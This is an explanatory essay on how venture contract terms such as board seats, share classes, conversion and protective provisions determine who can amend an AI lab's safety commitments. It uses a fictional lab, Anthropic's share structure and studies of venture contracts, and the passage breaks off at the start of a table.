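# Control rights in venture contracts and the durability of AI lab safety commitments

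## How a venture-backed company is owned and governed

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, both funded their growth by selling stakes over successive funding rounds. A stake usually combines cash-flow rights, which entitle the holder to a share of the company's profits or of the proceeds if someone buys it, with control rights, which let the holder make, block or influence the company's decisions. Lawyers can separate the two. Investors bargain over both, and they often get more control than their percentage of the shares would suggest. The outcome matters to people outside the company when an AI lab has promised the public that it will develop its systems safely, because whoever holds the control rights may be able to get the promise changed or stop the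 lab from changing it.

### From founding to a third funding round

Larkspur AI is an imaginary lab. Its three founders, all researchers, incorporate it in Delaware, as most venture-backed companies do, by filing a charter (formally a certificate of incorporation) with the state. The company issues common stock, the ordinary kind of share, and each share carries one vote. The founders receive 8 million shares and early employees receive 2 million.

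A year later Larkspur needs $10 million for computing. A venture fund agrees to value the company at $40 million before the investment, or $4 for each of the 10 million existing shares, and buys 2.5 million new shares at that price. The new shares are preferred stock, which carries votes and vetoes that common stock lacks. If the company sells for a low price, preferred holders typically get their money back before common holders receive anything. This round is called Series A, and Series B and Series C follow at higher prices, each with new investors.

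| | At founding | After Series A | After Series B | After Series C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money raised, price per share | – | $10m at $4 | $50m at $16 | $250m at $64 |
| Founders (common) | 80% | 64% | 51.2% | 41.0% |
| Employees (common) | 20% | 16% | 12.8% | 10.2% |
| Series A investor | – | 20% | 16% | 12.8% |
| Series B investor | – | – | 20% | 16% |
| Series C investor | – | – | – | 20% |

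The founders never sell a share. Their percentage falls by half because the company keeps issuing new ones.

Each round also needs a new charter, since a series of preferred stock exists only if the charter provides for it. Some charters let the board create new series by itself, but the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the model charter of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, the American industry's trade body), describes this as unusual in a venture-backed company. Normally the board adopts a resolution proposing the amendment, the stockholders approve it, and the company files the new text.

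The contracts change along with the charter. In the opening clauses of NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), existing investors with enough shares to amend the old agreement accept the new one in place of their earlier rights. The threshold is an agreed fraction of the preferred stock, so larger investors can rewrite a small early investor's contract. Every funding round therefore reopens all the terms at a time when the company needs money.

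### What stockholders decide and what the board decides

Stockholders elect and remove directors and approve charter amendments, most mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and its dissolution. The board of directors decides the rest. It hires and fires the chief executive, approves the budget and delegates daily business to management. By default, the board or managers decide whether Larkspur trains a larger model, how long to test it and when to release it, without a stockholder vote. An investor who wants a say needs a board seat or a clause that requires the investor's consent to certain decisions. The standard vetoes cover matters such as issuing new shares, taking on debt and selling the company.

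The charter and a voting agreement together determine who sits on the board. Under the model charter, the preferred holders elect some directors, the common holders elect others, and all holders voting together elect the rest. In the voting agreement, the stockholders promise each other to vote for particular people. The sample board in NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020) has one director for the lead investor, one for the other investors, one for the common holders, the chief executive, and one or more outsiders acceptable to the other directors.

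Suppose Larkspur adopts that board with a single outsider, and one of the founders is chief executive. The founders then hold two of the five seats. If the outsider sides with the investors, three directors can dismiss the chief executive. NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025) then requires every stockholder who signed it, including the founders, to vote to remove the dismissed executive from the board and elect the successor. A founder group with 41% of the shares can therefore go from two seats to one without losing a contested stockholder vote.

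Directors owe duties to the company and all its stockholders, no matter who picked them, whereas stockholders may generally vote as they like. In a public benefit corporation, the form Anthropic chose, directors must also weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

### The documents, and which of them outsiders can read

A round begins with a term sheet, a few pages on which the company and the lead investor set out price, board seats and vetoes before the lawyers draft anything longer. Most of it is not binding. In NVCA's version, the only binding promises are that the company will not seek a rival offer during a stated period and will keep the terms confidential. The investor has not yet committed to invest. According to a footnote in that version, a "nonbinding" term sheet may still create a duty to negotiate in good faith in Delaware, New York and some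 other places. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), Delaware's Supreme Court enforced such a duty, which the parties had agreed to, even though the term sheet was unsigned and had the footer "Non Binding Terms" on every page.

The binding terms go into several longer documents. The share purchase agreement covers the sale of shares to investors, and another contract restricts sales of stock by founders and employees. Four kinds of document matter most for control.

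| Document | What it covers | Who can change it | Can the public read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | Classes of shares, votes, vetoes, conversion | The board and a stockholder vote, plus any class whose consent the charter requires | Yes, from the state |
| Investors' rights agreement | Information, the right to buy into later rounds, often a list of decisions that need an investor director's approval | The company and investors with an agreed fraction of the shares | Usually only once the company files to list its shares |
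| Voting agreement | Who fills each board seat; often a duty to support a sale of the company that stated majorities approve | The company and stated majorities of the signatories | Seldom before a listing |
| Side letter | Whatever one investor negotiates for itself | The company and that investor | Rarely |

Some side letters are minor, but the parties can write one that overrides everything else they sign. NVCA's drafters give the example of a foreign investor awaiting clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Until clearance comes, the side letter cancels any control that the other agreements would have given the investor.

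The charter is the only one of the standard documents that a company files with a government agency, as the law firm Gesmer points out in *NVCA Forms*, so anyone can request it from Delaware. Zach Stein-Perlman requested Anthropic's while the company was still private and wrote up the results in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. He was most interested in the size of the vote needed to change the arrangements for the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board. The software developer Simon Willison later used the same files to track the company's stated purpose over time. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 charter committed Anthropic to develop advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that this wording had changed within a few years.

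The contracts stay private until a company prepares to sell shares to the public, when securities law requires it to file the important ones as exhibits. BETA Technologies' *Amended and Restated Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) became public three days after its date, and its parties include investors from five separate share issues. Filed contracts may still omit some terms. Alumis' *Amended and Restated Investors' Rights Agreement* (2024) opens with a notice that the company has left out certain terms as immaterial and confidential, and marks each omission with asterisks. Before such a filing, anyone writing about a private lab's investor contracts had to rely on the charter, press reports and guesswork.

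### Why a table of shareholdings reveals little about control

After Larkspur's third round, the founders and employees together hold 51.2% of the shares, but the share table alone doesn't show who controls the company. If the charter requires holders of 60% of the existing preferred stock to approve any new preferred stock, the Series C investor can block it. That investor owns 20% of the company but 41% of the preferred, which leaves the Series A and Series B investors with only 59%. If the threshold were a simple majority, Series A and Series B could approve the new stock by themselves, and Series C would lose its veto even though everyone's shareholdings were the same.

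Anthropic went further and wrote the separation of votes from money into its share classes. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed on October 26 before listing, the company described five classes of common stock:

- Class A has one vote per share and full cash-flow rights. It is the class the public can buy.
- Class N has the same cash-flow rights and no vote except where the law requires one. Its holders are mainly business partners.
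- Class F is a single share, which a company owned by the seven co-founders holds. It has 50.1% of the general vote and no cash-flow rights.
- Class T is also a single share. It lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board, and has no cash-flow rights either.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, votes on a few matters only and pays nothing.

Voting power at Anthropic is far out of proportion to economic ownership. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each co-founder's Class A holding at about 240 million shares and gives 846.8 million shares as about 5% of the company, which implies some 17 billion shares in all. By this rough arithmetic, the seven co-founders would have about a tenth of the cash-flow rights but more than half of the general vote. Amazon and Google,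 which Lichtenberg counts among the Class N holders, have large economic stakes and practically no vote. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed a public offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for shares whose holders, by the company's own account, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

The share classes do not show what Amazon or Google can do under contract. A shareholder with no votes may still have consent rights in a side letter or leverage as a supplier.

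### Conversion into common stock

Preferred holders can convert their shares to common stock at any time. Under the model charter, each preferred share converts into a number of common shares equal to its original price divided by a "conversion price". The two prices start out equal, so each preferred share initially converts into one common share. Until they convert, preferred holders have the votes their shares would carry as common stock.

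The ratio moves if the company later sells shares more cheaply. The formula in NVCA's term sheet is

CP₂ = CP₁ × (A + B) / (A + C)

where CP₁ and CP₂ are the old and new conversion prices, A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old conversion price, and C is the number it actually bought. Suppose Larkspur's third round had gone badly and the company had sold 5 million shares at $8, half the Series B price. A is 15.625 million, B is $40 million divided by $16, or 2.5 million, and C is 5 million. The Series B conversion price drops from $16 to about $14.06. Each Series B share now counts as 1.14 common shares, and the investor has about 3.56 million votes where it used to have 3.125 million. It has paid nothing for the extra ones.

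All the preferred stock can also convert to common stock at once, usually when the company holds a public offering above a stated price and size. The conversion happens just before the offering closes and ends the vetoes and board seats attached to the preferred stock. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied 213 venture investments and found such a clause in 95% of the financing rounds, according to Chicago Booth's *Bargaining Power*. On average, the offering price had to be three times what the investors had paid. Investors who get that price keep their cash-flow rights but give up most of their control.

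The other trigger for conversion is a vote of the preferred holders, which can convert a minority's shares without its consent. In *Greenmont v. Mary's Gone Crackers*, a 2012 Delaware case, one investor could veto changes to the rights of its own series but could not block conversion. The majority converted all the preferred stock, including that investor's, and the court allowed it.

### Safety commitments and durability

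A safety commitment is a lab's stated promise to limit or set conditions on its development or release of AI for safety reasons, or a governance arrangement meant to secure those limits or conditions. Commitments take several forms. A published policy sets out the tests or safeguards required before the lab trains or releases a model. A purpose clause in the charter requires directors to weigh a public benefit alongside profit. A trust or nonprofit with the power to appoint directors means that investors do not choose the whole board. A contract gives an outside party, such as an evaluator or an investor, terms it may be able to enforce. A promise to a government involves an official who can object. A conditional pledge takes effect only if rivals also act. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally accept evaluators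 inside the company but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Durability is how hard a commitment is to undo, measured by who must consent, by what vote, after what notice, and who can sue. It doesn't depend on whether the people who made the commitment are sincere. Suppose Larkspur's founders promise never to release a model before outside testers have examined it. If the promise appears only on the company's website, management or the board can quickly delete it, and a member of the public who objects will usually have no contract to sue on. Deleting the promise from the company's charter would take a board resolution and a majority of the votes. The founders hold 41.0% of the votes and the investors 48.8%, so neither group has a majority alone, and the employees' votes can decide the outcome if the two groups disagree.

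Some charters require the preferred stockholders' consent to any amendment. Under such a charter, Larkspur's investors could block the founders from adding a safety clause after the Series A round, and could also block a later board from removing one that was already there when they invested.

Investors' contracts have named parties, written procedures for amendment, and claimants with money at risk and access to lawyers. Most promises to the public have none of these. But many investor rights end when the company lists its shares, while a promise written into the charter or a trust can continue. Whether a lab's promise to the public outlasts its contracts with investors depends on which document contains the promise and who has the votes to amend that document at the next funding round.

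## What studies of venture contracts have found about control

Venture investors bargain for board seats, votes and vetoes as well as a share of the money, although they could take a larger share and leave every decision to the founders. Founders agree to this even though they would much rather run their own company. Economists offered an explanation in the early 1990s. Since then, several teams have collected actual contracts and counted the terms, and the counts fit the theory better in some places than in others.

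### Why investors want control

Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, argues that control matters because founders and investors cannot write down in advance what the company should do in every situation. Economists call a contract with such gaps "incomplete". In one of his examples, a biotech company is looking for a diabetes cure when new research favours a different approach. The contract will not settle whether the company should switch, because nobody foresaw the question, but the parties can agree beforehand on who will decide. Another explanation is that control lets investors stop managers from wasting their money. Hart found this insufficient, because if waste were the whole problem, investors could tie the manager's pay to the company's value and would not need a vote.

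Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, worked out who should get the right to decide when an entrepreneur with no money needs a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about benefits from the project that can't be paid out in cash, which economists call private benefits. Hart's examples include personal satisfaction, reputation and the power to give jobs to incompetent relatives. A founder's wish to develop AI more cautiously than the market rewards would also count, since the investor earns nothing from it.

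The following example, which extends one of Hart's, illustrates the argument. A founder keeps 10% of the cash-flow rights and an investor gets 90%. A few years later the product turns out to be either weak or promising, with equal probability, and someone must decide whether to close the company or continue. Closing it brings in $300 million in either case. Continuing brings in $100 million if the product is weak and $220 million if it is promising. The founder values running the company at $100 million, on top of her share of the cash.

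| Who decides | If the product is weak | If it is promising | Investor receives, on average | Cash plus private benefit, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | Continue | Continue | $144m | $260m |
| Investor | Close | Close | $270m | $300m |
| Investor if weak, founder if promising | Close | Continue | $234m | $310m |

The founder always wants to continue. Even with a weak product, she would get $30 million from closing, against $10 million in cash and a $100 million private benefit from continuing. The investor always wants to close, because he gets 90% of the cash and closing brings in the most, $300 million. The investor is right when the company is weak, because closing it gains $200 million in cash and costs the founder her $100 million private benefit, but the founder is right when it is promising, because closing then gains only $80 million at the same cost.

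Suppose the company needs $200 million to start. If the founder always decides, the investor expects to get back $144 million and won't invest. Giving the investor the founder's 10% as well would raise that only to $160 million, so a bigger share of the money cannot replace control here. If the investor always decides, it gets its money back but closes some companies that are worth continuing. Under the last arrangement, the investor expects $234 million, which is enough, and both decisions are correct.

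It matters who holds the right at the start, even if the founder and investor can bargain later, because the investor can buy the founder's consent more easily than she can buy the investor's. If the founder controls a weak company, the investor can pay her to close it. She would need at least $80 million, and even at that price the investor would receive $194 million on average, less than it put in. If the investor controls a promising company, the founder would have to compensate it for losing $72 million, but she has no savings and her tenth of the proceeds is worth only $22 million.

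The best arrangement also depends on how much money the company needs. If it needed only $100 million, the investor could lend it without risk, because the company brings in at least $100 million whatever anyone decides. The founder would then own everything above the debt and would make the right choice in both cases, so the investor would need no control. If the company needed $270 million, only full investor control would work. The investor needs more control as the funding need grows relative to what the company can reliably pay back. Steven Kaplan made the same point to founders who find venture contracts harsh, telling Chicago Booth that without certain terms, "the VCs won't give you any money".

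Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton's main result about shifting control holds only under an additional condition. The parties also need a trigger that a court can check. Goldstein's lecture notes on the model, *Financial Contracting*, explain that a measurable signal will do if it closely tracks the company's true condition. The notes list as a limitation that control shifts in the model after any bad news, whereas a lender gains control only when the borrower misses a payment. The same logic can also call for investors to take control after success. In Hart's example, a start-up succeeds and outgrows its founder, who refuses to leave, so the investor ought to gain control. He suspects that contracts rarely work this way because a founder has little reason to strive for a success that will lead to her removal.

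### Who held the votes and the board seats

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) is still the fullest test of these ideas against real contracts. Kaplan and Strömberg asked 14 venture capital firms for documents on as many investments as each would share, and received contracts for 213 funding rounds at 119 companies. The rounds date from December 1986 to April 1999, most of them from 1996 onwards, and 98 were the company's first from venture investors. About two-fifths of the companies were in software and information technology. The median round was $4.5 million.

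They sorted board seats into those that investors controlled, those that founders controlled, and outsider seats that both sides had to agree on. Because seats and votes could change with later events, they measured each twice. For the board, they recorded its make-up when the round closed and what it would become if the company did badly. For votes, they calculated the investors' share if management met every target and stayed long enough to earn all its stock, and again if it did neither. They combined the holdings of all the venture investors in a company and treated them as a single investor.

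| Who has a majority | Investors | Founders | Neither | Investors, first rounds only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board seats at closing | 25% | 14% | 61% | 12% |
| Board seats if the company does badly | 36% | 12% | 52% | 27% |
| Votes if management meets its targets and stays | 53% | 24% | 24% | 41% |
| Votes if it does neither | 69% | 12% | 19% | 61% |

Investors had a majority of shareholder votes about twice as often as they had a majority of board seats. On three boards in five, neither investors nor founders had a majority without the support of outside directors. Kaplan and Strömberg thought it plausible that these directors would side with the investors as the founder's performance declined, so a board that looks balanced at closing may soon favor the investors.

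Investors had a larger share of the votes than of the cash-flow rights but a slightly smaller share of the board seats, so the data only partly support the common belief that investors get more control than they pay for. On average, when management met its targets, investors held 47% of the cash-flow rights and 54% of the votes. Founders also had slightly more votes than their stake implied. Employees and other holders had 22% of the cash-flow rights but only 13% of the votes, partly because stock options carry no vote until their owners have earned them. Investors had 41% of the board seats, and founders had a larger share of the seats than of the cash-flow rights.

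Counting only board seats and votes can understate an investor's control because it leaves out vetoes. Ola Bengtsson's *Covenants in Venture Capital Contracts* (2011) found that venture investors hold contractual vetoes even though, as shareholders, they have other strong means of control. Contracts that promised investors a larger fixed payoff had 1.6 more vetoes than contracts that promised a smaller one. Investors with a large fixed payoff have less to gain from risky growth, and Bengtsson argues that vetoes address the conflict this creates. Contracts that did not require an investor majority on the board had 0.6 more vetoes than those that did, so investors seem to use vetoes partly as a substitute for seats.

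### How control shifted with performance

Kaplan and Strömberg found that, in general, investors get full control if the company does badly, founders keep or gain control as its performance improves, and investors give up most of their special rights if it does very well. This matches Aghion and Bolton's argument.

Some contracts had elaborate triggers for shifting control. In one round, investors would take voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed figure. In another, they would get three more board seats if the company's net worth was low. At one company, investors would gain a board majority if it did not recruit a chief executive within nine months. Some triggers applied to founders' rights. One founder could veto a sale of the company for three years, provided the company achieved at least 80% of planned revenue and profit. Some founders would lose their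 votes but keep their cash-flow rights if the company dismissed them for cause.

Triggers like these were less common than the examples suggest. In 73% of rounds, at least one right depended on a later event, but that event was often just the founder staying with the company. Excluding that condition, the figure was 53%. Voting control could switch in 18% of rounds, and 18% had a provision giving investors control of the board after bad results. Some rounds probably had both. Most contracts fixed at the start who had control, which could then change only through the directors' choices or a new round.

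Board rights depended on financial performance in only 0.5% of rounds, and on a missed payment in 19%. The payment was usually for a redemption, in which the company had to buy back the investors' shares if they asked, typically after five years. Investors had this right in 79% of rounds. When the company could not pay, about a third of these contracts gave investors control of the board, the right to sell the company, or both. Goldstein's objection to the model therefore has some force for boards, where control usually shifted after a missed payment, as it does under a loan. Vote triggers fit the theory better, since more of them depended directly on results.

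Investors also kept control by withholding money. In 15% of rounds, they paid part of the promised sum at closing and the rest only after the company had met conditions such as completing a clinical trial, hiring an executive or winning a patent. These conditions were most common where investors already controlled the company. Kaplan and Strömberg offer two explanations. Some conditions are hard to verify, and investors may accept vague ones only if they have enough control to judge whether the company has met them. Or the conditions may protect the founder by limiting what a controlling investor can withhold. The contracts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the difference matters to a founder who has to show that the company has earned its next payment.

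Investors were almost 30 percentage points more likely to control the votes when the company had no revenue yet, and about 20 points less likely when the founder had already taken a company public or sold one to a public company. They also had more voting control in volatile industries and in those with a lot of physical assets. Kaplan and Strömberg suggest that a company with more physical assets depends less on its founder's particular skills, so overruling or replacing her would do the company less harm.

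Even so, the party with a majority of the votes often did not control the board. Kaplan and Strömberg grouped 96 companies by their early contracts. In one group of 29, investors nearly always had a majority of the votes, but outside directors held the balance on about two-thirds of the boards. In another group of 20, founders usually had the majority of the votes, and outside directors usually held the balance on the board. Someone who knew only the votes, or only the board seats, would have misjudged who had control in about half the sample.

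### What happened in later rounds

As companies raised more money, founders lost cash-flow rights, votes and board seats to investors. Board seats shifted more slowly than votes. Terms that automatically gave investors control if the company performed badly also became less common, as investors came to hold control outright.

A struggling company could lose control to its investors through a clause in the existing contract, or by running short of money and having to sell more shares. Dilution from selling shares can happen without a contractual trigger or a missed target, and it is how Larkspur's founders lost their majority.

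Working from a 2001 version of Kaplan and Strömberg's research, Hart listed among their findings that investors have less control in late rounds, and took this as support for Aghion and Bolton's model. He reasoned that a company near completion needs little cash relative to its prospects, so its founder can keep control. But the paper Kaplan and Strömberg published in 2003 shows investor control rising in later rounds. They also found this consistent with the model, because investors had put in more money and wanted control in return. A theory that can explain either result is hard to refute with evidence about rounds alone, but it does suggest checking whether a particular company's need for money is growing faster than the receipts investors can count on.

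The parties also renegotiated terms from an earlier round in about 30% of later rounds (34 cases). In 11 cases they changed the price at which preferred stock converts automatically at a public offering, typically raising it, which makes it harder for the company to end the investors' special rights. In 10 cases they changed what investors would receive in a sale or liquidation. Less often, they changed founders' vesting or performance targets, or investors waived a milestone. Kaplan and Strömberg think the true rate is higher, because they had documents for only 59% of the rounds these companies had completed.

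The original terms still matter when the two sides renegotiate, because they determine what each side gets if the talks fail. For example, if investors have a right to their money back and the company cannot pay, the founder has to offer them something for an extension.

### Which terms investors insist on

Contracts show the terms the parties agreed to but not how hard they negotiated over them. For *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (NBER, 2016), Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and Strebulaev surveyed 885 institutional venture capitalists between November 2015 and March 2016. Most were graduates of leading business schools or alumni of the Kauffman Fellows training programme, so the survey is not a random sample of the industry.

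The investors rated how flexible they are in negotiating each of twelve terms. Gompers and colleagues put the answers on a scale from −100 ("not at all flexible") to +100 ("extremely flexible"), with zero meaning "somewhat flexible". The table shows some of the averages beside how often similar terms appear in Kaplan and Strömberg's contracts.

| Term | Share of rounds, 1986–99 | Flexibility, 2015–16 |
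| --- | --- | --- |
| Right to invest in the next round | – | −47 |
| Priority in a liquidation, for at least the sum invested | 98% | −29 |
| More shares if a later round is cheaper (anti-dilution) | 95% | −25 |
| Investor control of the board | 25% | −17 |
| Founders earn their shares over time (vesting) | 41% | −17 |
| Money back first, then a share of the rest (participation) | 39% | −2 |
| Right to sell shares back to the company (redemption) | 79% | +4 |
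| Dividends (in the contracts, those that build up unpaid) | 44% | +28 |

Investors were least flexible about the right to buy into the next round. This right protects their percentage ownership, and so their share of the votes, when the company issues new shares, but it doesn't itself give them a say over any decision. Board control ranked fifth of the twelve terms on average, just behind the company's valuation, but industries differed widely. Healthcare investors scored −43 on board control, their least flexible term, while information technology investors scored −8.

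Four-fifths of the rounds in the 1990s included redemption rights, and failure to redeem was the usual event that gave investors control of the board. By 2016 investors described redemption as one of the terms they would most readily give up, especially in California, where it scored +20. The survey did not count contracts, so it doesn't show how often investors actually dropped the term. But if redemption rights have become rarer, investors have less access to the main mechanism by which those in Kaplan and Strömberg's study took over boards after a bad result. Control would then depend more on who fills the seats at the start and on the terms of the next round.

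Investors also have influence outside their contracts. In the survey, about 60% said they deal with a company at least once a week in the first six months after investing, and 87% reported giving strategic guidance. On average, they helped recruit board members at 58% of their companies. Where neither side has a board majority, helping to choose the outside director may be worth more than one additional seat.

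### Whether control makes companies worth more

Gompers and colleagues interpret investors' reluctance to negotiate these terms as a sign that the terms make companies more valuable. But investors would be just as reluctant to negotiate terms that moved value from founders to themselves. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to know what the same company would have been worth under a different contract.

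Simple comparisons can't show whether contract terms affect how companies perform, because good investors tend to find good companies. If experienced investors ask for board seats and their companies do well, the seats may have contributed nothing. Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2018), in *Venture Capital Contracts*, addressed this problem with a model in which founders and investors meet partly by chance, and each must either sign a deal or keep looking. Chance produces pairs that skill alone would not, which helps separate the effect of the contract from the quality of the people who signed it. They collected data on more than 10,000 first venture rounds between 2002 and 2015. According to a later 2018 draft of the paper, they could use between 1,695 and 2,581 contracts after filtering, depending on the outcome they were measuring.

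One study found that in almost all deals, investors got a larger share than was best for the company. For a given founder and investor, the average company's value rises with the investor's share up to 16% and falls beyond that. Participation rights and investor board seats also lowered the company's value while giving investors a larger part of it. Most theories predict that investor board seats raise a company's value, because directors are supposed to prevent mistakes.

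In the published version, Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2021) conclude that better investors use their bargaining power to get terms that favor themselves, but still leave both the company and the founder better off because of what else they contribute. The findings therefore don't imply that founders should avoid strong investors. The estimates cover only first rounds and depend on the model fairly describing how deals come about. With those reservations, the result weakens the case for assuming that every control right in a contract is there because it helps the company, since some are there because of the investor's bargaining power.

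In all of this work, "value" means value to the founder and the investors. Aghion and Bolton's ideal decision maximises the sum of cash and private benefit, without counting harm to people outside the company. An arrangement can therefore be efficient in this sense even if it leads the company to release a dangerous product.

### How far the findings carry to AI labs

The latest contract sample ends in 2015, and the survey followed within months, so none of the samples can include a round by Anthropic or the for-profit OpenAI. The frequencies above therefore help show what investors have wanted and why, but they are a poor guide to what any lab signed. Commercial databases are not a safe substitute. When Kaplan and Strömberg compared their contracts with the records of Venture Economics, then one of the industry's two main data services, they found significant inaccuracies in 95 of the 213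 rounds.

The sums are also much larger now, with Anthropic's public offering roughly 20,000 times the size of the median round in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample. In the theory, a larger round does not by itself give investors more control, because its size matters only in relation to what they expect to get back. If the company in the worked example could bring in ten times as much under every decision, the investor would recover its $200 million whoever was in charge, and the founder could refuse to share control. A lab that investors expect to become enormously valuable can therefore raise a great deal on founder-friendly terms. If its spending outran those expectations, the same lab could face much harsher terms, and new investors might then want to reopen a promise about safety, among other things.

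It is less clear whether AI companies in general get better terms, though the survey offers some hints. Over half of the information technology investors said that competition for deals affects the valuations they offer, twice the proportion in healthcare, and they were far more flexible about board control. That fits the idea that founders keep more control when investors compete for them. But late-stage investors, who offer 50% more term sheets for each deal they close and so appear to face more competition, were about as flexible on board control as early-stage investors (−13 against −16). They were also less willing to give up redemption rights, so a lab raising a late round cannot count on competition alone to soften every term.

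Anthropic and OpenAI are also exceptional survivors. By the end of 1999, a quarter of Kaplan and Strömberg's companies had gone public and another 13% had been acquired, rates they considered only modestly better than usual. Their typical contract had to work for a company that might fail. The leading labs are among the most successful companies, where investors give up their special rights but keep their cash-flow rights. Anthropic's listing follows that pattern but goes further than ordinary conversion, which ends with equal votes per share. The gap between the Anthropic co-founders' votes and their cash-flow rights is far larger than the averages in the venture studies.

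The theory fits least well where an investor is also a supplier. Kaplan and Strömberg tested it on venture capitalists because such investors care about returns and get little else from control. A cloud company that buys shares in a lab may also sell it computing, and so may profit from the lab's growth even when its shares do badly. In the worked example, an investor in charge of the promising company would close it to gain $72 million, but would keep it open if the investor also earned $80 million by supplying it. With supply profits above $180 million, the investor would keep even the weak company open, while a purely financial investor with the same shares would want to close it. Kaplan and Strömberg counted all of a company's venture investors as one, which assumes that they don't disagree in this way. That assumption was reasonable for a few firms that often invest together, but it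 is much less reasonable for a lab whose backers include its suppliers.

Corporate investors have long accepted less formal control than their stakes would suggest. Cestone (2014), in *Venture Capital Meets Contract Theory*, points to partnerships in which a large drug company takes most of the equity in a biotech start-up but few or no board seats. She explains that an investor can support the company with advice and business connections, which requires no control, or interfere in its choice of projects, which does. A large stake that rises and falls with the company's success encourages the investor to help. If the investor also has control, the stake encourages it to interfere too much, and the founder stops looking for good projects because she expects to be overruled. The founder therefore does best to sell such an investor a large stake and keep control of decisions. Cestone considers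 corporate investors the clearest case because their interests may conflict with the start-up's, so they need a strong financial reason to help it.

Amazon and Google hold Class N stock in Anthropic that carries almost no votes, which seems to fit Cestone's prediction. This does not prove her model right, since a partner might also accept non-voting stock to avoid scrutiny from competition authorities, or because the founders could find other buyers. The model also assumes that an investor without formal control cannot interfere with the choice of projects. A supplier of scarce computing power might be able to interfere by setting conditions on what it supplies, and this influence would not show up in a count of votes or board seats.

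Anthropic's board does not fit the older categories either. In Kaplan and Strömberg's study, investors and founders agreed on the outside directors, so each side had a say in who would break a tie. Coding Anthropic's board by their method would require a fourth kind of seat, for the directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects.

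## Protective provisions: vetoes held by a class of shares

Protective provisions let preferred holders block some company decisions even when they would lose a vote of all shareholders. Business Law Today defines a protective provision as a list in the charter of actions that the company cannot take without the prior consent of a stated percentage of the preferred stock. Lawyers negotiate these lists closely because Delaware courts give preferred holders only the special rights that the text clearly grants. Several items on the usual list affect whether a company can pay to develop its technology, and on whose terms, though none concerns how it develops that technology.

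### The standard list

Under the September 2023 text of NVCA's model charter, the veto lasts as long as an agreed minimum number of preferred shares remains outstanding. During that time the company needs the consent of the "Requisite Holders", meaning holders of an agreed percentage of all the preferred stock, before it does any of the following:

- **Sale, merger or closure.** This covers dissolving the company, merging it, or selling or exclusively licensing substantially all its assets.
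- **Charter and bylaws.** The broad version covers every amendment. A milder version covers only amendments that harm the preferred stock's special rights.
- **New shares.** The company may not create or issue stock, or increase the number of shares the charter authorizes. An optional exception frees stock that ranks below the existing preferred.
- **Dividends and buybacks.** There are exceptions, such as buying back a departing employee's shares at cost.
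- **Debt.** The parties usually fill in a dollar limit or exempt borrowing that the investors' directors approve.
- **Subsidiaries.** The company may not own part of a subsidiary and leave the rest to others, or sell off a subsidiary's shares.
- **Board size.** The company may not add or remove board seats, or change how many votes a director has.

NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page reports later revisions to its model charter and describes every draft as only a starting point. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, lists of protective provisions tend to be short in a company's first funding rounds and to grow as it raises more money, sometimes with separate votes for separate series of shares.

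Investors who want a veto over senior stock need a separate item on new shares, and without it they may lack a veto they thought they had. NVCA's drafters warn that, under Delaware law, creating a new series that ranks ahead of the existing preferred would generally not count as an amendment that adversely affects the existing preferred. The existing shares keep the same rights on paper, even though holders of the new series get paid first.

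Each item on the list gives preferred holders the power to block an action. They can't use it to make the company sell itself, borrow money or rewrite its charter, because the board has to propose those things. Their leverage comes from the company's need for consent, so an investor who can block a financing may ask for something unrelated in return for approving it. For a few matters, such as employee stock plans, the model charter lets the investors' directors give approval in place of the preferred vote.

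Whether an act in breach of a protective provision is void from the beginning depends on the provision's wording, although Built In tells founders that such an act is void. In *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical*, a 2010 case that NVCA's drafters discuss, the court refused to cancel notes that a company had issued without a preferred holder's required consent. It reasoned that money could compensate the investor, while cancelling the notes might bankrupt the company. NVCA's model charter now offers optional wording that makes an unapproved act "null and void ab initio". Delaware courts have declined to weigh the hardships in the same way when the parties have agreed to such wording.

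### Series votes and class votes

Suppose a lab has 60 million common shares and three series of preferred stock, and every share carries one vote. It later sells 60 million shares of Series D.

| Holder | Shares | All votes, before D | Preferred votes, before D | All votes, after D | Preferred votes, after D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 60m | 60% | – | 37.5% | – |
| Series A | 15m | 15% | 37.5% | 9.4% | 15% |
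| Series B | 15m | 15% | 37.5% | 9.4% | 15% |
| Series C | 10m | 10% | 25% | 6.3% | 10% |
| Series D | 60m | – | – | 37.5% | 60% |

Before Series D, the charter might require a majority of Series C to approve new senior stock in a separate vote, which lawyers call a series vote. Anyone with just over 5 million Series C shares, little more than 5% of all the votes in the company, could then block the new stock. If the charter instead requires a majority of all the preferred stock voting together as a class, consent takes just over 20 million of the 40 million preferred votes. Series A and Series B have 30 million between them, so they can approve the new stock even if all of Series C objects.

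The required percentage matters too. The next table assumes that all the preferred vote together and that each series votes as a block.

| Preferred votes needed for consent | Whose agreement is enough before D | Whose agreement is enough after D |
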